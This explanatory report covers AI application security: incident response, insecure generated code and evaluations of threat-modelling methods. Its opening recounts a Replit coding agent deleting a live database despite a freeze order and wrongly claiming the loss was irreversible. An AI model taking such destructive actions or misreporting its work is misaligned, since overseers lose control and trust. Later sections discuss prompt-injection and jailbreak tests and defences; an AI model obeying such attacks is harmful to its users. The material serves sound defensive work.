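In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but only in his messages to the agent, which still had access to the live data. The agent then reported that the deletion was irreversible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

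No attacker was involved. A real freeze would have revoked the agent's write access to the database. The case also shows that people should find out what they can recover by checking the backup system directly rather than asking the agent.

Insecure code is harder to notice than a missing database because it usually works. In 2025 Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks. About 45% of the solutions contained a known type of security flaw, as did over 70% of those in Java. Veracode chose tasks in which such flaws were likely to arise, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to generated code in general. Newer models may also do better. The calendar library's company could run its scanner on a few hundred of its own assistant's recent changes and have a developer check a sample by hand, since scanners miss some flaws.

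A flaw in the library would affect everyone who installs it, so the review rule gives a very low threshold, and the company should not merge generated code without review. The repository should require a completed scan, passing tests and a developer's approval, and should treat a missing result as a failure.

### Handling an incident

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat security failures in language model applications as a normal part of operation and prepare a response to them. Much of that preparation concerns the log. For each output, it should record:

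- the input file, the retrieved documents and the result of every tool call
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the conversion software
- the action the harness took and the person who approved it

The hospital should record whether the radiologist saw the AI result before writing the report. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a stored document that keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions, since someone may have planted it. The agent must not be able to change or delete the log.

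When something goes wrong, the team should first stop the application from acting by cancelling the agent's credentials, stopping its jobs and replacing every key the agent could read. Closing the chat window is not enough, because a job may still be running and a stolen key works without the application. The shutdown is quicker if each component has its own credentials, because the wholesaler can then cut off the invoice service without locking out its clerks. Before anyone wipes a machine, the team should copy its logs and files as evidence.

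Restoring the model alone may not restore the earlier behaviour, which also depended on the prompt, the settings and the retrieval index. The team should save working combinations of all four and restore them together. If the council finds a poisoned tender, it can restore an index from before the tender arrived and add the later genuine documents again. If a company rents its model, the provider may have withdrawn the old version, in which case staff have to do the work by hand until the new one passes its tests. Backups need credentials that the agent never holds.

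The team must then find the decisions that the fault affected. If the hospital's detector was faulty for 12 days and processed 200 scans a day, the team has 2,400 scans to consider. Radiologists should start with the scans where the detector found nothing and the reader agreed, since the reader may have relied on the detector. The hospital can list these scans only if it logged negative results as well as positive ones. The wholesaler would search for every payment that the faulty version proposed, and the calendar library's company would search for every release that included the bad code.

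Whom to notify depends on the harm. The wholesaler should call its bank at once, because a bank can sometimes stop a recent transfer. The hospital should tell the manufacturer and the doctors of any patients whose diagnosis may change, and those doctors can tell the patients. US rules also give hospitals ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The company responsible for the library should publish an advisory that names the affected versions. Under EU data protection law, an organisation has 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

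A rehearsal shows whether these measures work. The wholesaler could switch off the model for a morning and see how many invoices its clerks can process. It could then restore last month's version on a test machine and measure how long it takes to list every payment proposed on a chosen day. The team should run the exercise once while the lead developer is on holiday, to check whether anyone else can cancel the keys.

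## How well do threat-modelling methods find the threats that matter?

A rehearsal tests a team's response to the threats it has listed, but it can't reveal threats the team overlooked. Several published methods are meant to find more of the threats that come with an AI model, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) points out that few studies look at how threat modelling works in practice, with or without AI.

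### Three methods on one email service

In the test closest to the wholesaler's situation, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) applied three methods to a small company's product. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. Three of the processes use rented language models.

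The researchers screened 337 papers, found eight with suitable methods and chose three. The first, the AI-as-a-Service framework, lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. The second, ADMIn, starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that adds prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram and takes threats from MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base.

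The researchers applied each method to four processes they considered AI-aided, although they gave the count as three, and to the flows in and out of those processes. They then matched the results to OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
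| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| Supply chain, output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | None | None | None |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this product. Two methods covered four of the other nine categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three.

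Missing prompt injection is a serious gap for a service that reads emails from outsiders. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists evasion, in which an attacker manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left out doubtful matches, but a more generous reader might have counted evasion as covering prompt injection, so their rule may explain part of the gap. But a developer who had never heard of prompt injection probably wouldn't discover it by reading about evasion.

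No method identified a supply-chain threat, although the company depends on another firm's models. According to the paper's summary, support for categories such as excessive agency is "limited or absent", and according to its discussion of the survey, no method found a threat of that kind.

A blank in the table could mean that the method missed a threat or that the product doesn't have it. The researchers had no independent list of the product's real threats, so they couldn't tell which. For the supply chain, a missed threat is much more likely.

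Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven points, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every point. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too much on a model's output. But the team members had only read a report on the results. They had not applied any of the methods, so they were guessing at the effort involved. The report included the comparison with OWASP's list, so their ratings may partly repeat that comparison. One of them called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that the team would have learned something from the OWASP list alone.

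### Earlier tests of STRIDE

Researchers have measured plain STRIDE more thoroughly, though mostly with students. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students for *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). Ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security controls yet. The work averaged 25.1 hours per team, about half of it spent writing up the threats. Two experts then checked the reports.

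On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats that applied to the system. The students found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching. In a later year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They found 31% of the applicable threats, at 0.5 correct threats per hour, and 76% of the threats they reported were correct.

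Teams' results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and reported 15 wrong ones, while another found 8 of 60 and reported 7 wrong ones. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, which is a concern for companies that rely on their own sense of whether a threat model is complete.

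The experts counted omissions against STRIDE's own catalogue, so a threat outside it could not count as missed. They also gave every entry the same weight, so a team that skipped several minor ways to overload a server would score worse than a team that missed only the flaw that would expose every subscriber. These figures therefore don't show that STRIDE misses two thirds of serious threats. Experienced analysts might also do better than students.

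The exercise did seem to improve the students' thinking. Before using STRIDE, the four later teams assumed that some form of authentication existed. Afterwards they asked for protected transmission of passwords, time limits on sessions and monitoring of suspicious logins. Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the system a second time, and the study can't separate the two effects because no group took a second look without STRIDE.

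The choice between versions of STRIDE may matter less than who applies it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference in correctness or speed between STRIDE per element and a variant that examines each flow together with the components at both ends. The experiment did not show that the two are equally good.

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students lists that mixed real and invented threats. Students who had both a data flow diagram and a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages, thought the data flow diagram was more useful. However, the data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well students recognised the real threats. The experiment tested how well people check a finished list,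 not how well they compile one, so it isn't a reason to stop drawing data flow diagrams. It does suggest also giving reviewers a step-by-step account of what the system does.

### Attackers with too much access

A method can also waste a team's time on attacks that nobody could carry out against their system. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could read, change or query, and compared the answers with what researchers assume about six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, membership inference, model stealing (copying a model by collecting its answers) and attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of the training data).

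All six attacks were possible in practice, but research tended to overstate the attacker's access. Published poisoning attacks often needed control of a larger share of the training data than companies let outsiders change. Attacks that learn from a model's answers often needed more queries than companies allowed.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It did not cover prompt injection, and the researchers did not seek out people who only used services such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't describe a company like the wholesaler. Its finding on poisoning is also less reassuring now that Souly's team has shown how few documents an attacker may need. The advice to check what access outsiders have still holds, and a team can follow it by filling in the access column of its threat table.

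### What made the chatbot safer?

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) report a much more impressive result, with attacks on a chatbot succeeding 80% of the time before they assessed it with their method and 15% afterwards. The method, which shares its name with an unrelated one from 2021, adapts the six STRIDE threat types to AI. For example, elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The chatbot was built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and it answered questions about an invented company's products and read customers' emails.

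The researchers ran 50 attack prompts three times each on a chatbot, added two defences, and tested the same chatbot again. They removed markup from retrieved documents and placed the retrieved text between markers so that the model would treat it as data. These defences are therefore the likely cause of the fall. The method at most led the researchers to them, and any checklist that includes prompt injection could have done the same. To credit the method, the researchers would have needed other teams to assess the same chatbot with plain STRIDE, the OWASP list or no method.

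Even the effect of the defences is uncertain. The success rate of direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%, but both defensive changes concern retrieved documents, so it isn't clear why they would stop a user's own message. Some of the percentages also don't match the 30 runs for each type of attack. For example, 15% of 30 is 4.5, so the researchers may have rounded their figures.

The attacks also did not adapt to the new defences. When Nasr's team retested a similar defence, adapted attacks nearly always got past it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested a single chatbot in a sandbox and that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

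### Threat models written by language models

A language model can draft a threat model in minutes, where people take weeks or months, so time is no longer much of an obstacle. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built at the bank JPMorgan Chase that turns an architecture diagram into a table of threats and responses. The researchers asked security experts to judge the quality and usefulness of its output for real banking systems, and concluded that the program has at least a baseline value for threat modellers. But experts may find a list useful even if it omits the worst threat. The bank has also kept the detailed prompts private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

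Crossman and colleagues also reviewed five earlier tools and described measured results for only one, ThreatModeling-LLM. Its developers scored it on ten banking systems, using a reference list of threats that came from Microsoft's threat modelling tool and was checked by experts. A high score shows that a model can reproduce this list. If Microsoft's tool missed a threat, and the experts only checked the threats already listed, a model loses no marks for missing it too.

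Other tests report errors on the narrower task of classifying threats that the model is given. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave models six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types each belonged to. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) used a similar task to test models with extra training in telecommunications or security. Both count false positives and false negatives, but a false negative here is a missing label, not a threat that the model failed to find.

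In their work on PriMod4AI, Savaliya and colleagues ran PILLAR, the older privacy tool, with GPT-4 Turbo. PILLAR produced threats under all seven LINDDUN headings for every data flow, and an analyst then removed the irrelevant ones. The analyst rejected about 29% of the headings as false alarms for the face authentication system and 17% for the driving system. These are one person's judgements, and a heading the analyst kept may still have contained wrong threats. Nobody could count the threats PILLAR missed, because neither system had a correct list of threats to compare against.

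### Why covering a list proves little

Before the analyst intervened, PILLAR covered every LINDDUN category for every flow, which would have given it a perfect coverage score. Removing the irrelevant threats lowered that score even though it improved the result. Any method could get a perfect score by copying the list of categories into its output.

A vague entry also counts as much towards coverage as a precise one. "Prompt injection may affect the model" would satisfy the OWASP category for the wholesaler's service without leading anyone to the notes field in the supplier register, where a supplier's text can affect later invoices. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both assigned prompt injection to all four processes in the email service, which gives the developers little idea of where to start.

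The choice of list can also favour a method. ThreatFinderAI takes some of its threats from OWASP, the organisation whose list Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used to score it. Because lists change, an unchanged method can score better or worse against a new edition.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a method never leads its users to ask about suppliers, they need another source for that question, such as a published list, which takes little effort to use.

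### A stronger trial

A better test would give the same systems to many independent teams of practising developers and randomly assign each team either a method or no method, with the same hours for all. Assessors who didn't know which method a team had used would judge whether each reported threat was real and how much damage it could do. The main result would be the share of severe threats each team missed, along with its false alarms and the hours it spent.

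Such a trial would have to be fairly large because teams differ so much. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the share of threats found had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between teams. With that variation, a trial needs about 25 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two methods would therefore take 50 teams and, at 25 hours a team, about 1,250 hours.

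The assessors would also need to know about threats that no team reported. Later incidents can reveal some of these. For example, the organisers could give teams the design of an email assistant from before anyone found a flaw like EchoLeak, and see which teams anticipate it. The participants must not have read about the flaw, and if a language model takes part, the flaw must have become public after the model's training data ended. Incidents reveal only the flaws that somebody discovered, so penetration testers should also examine the same systems.

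The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 severe threats, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it probably found about half of all severe threats, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are still missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because a threat that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other too. The wholesaler could make the same estimate without running a trial by asking two people to list threats separately and then comparing their lists.
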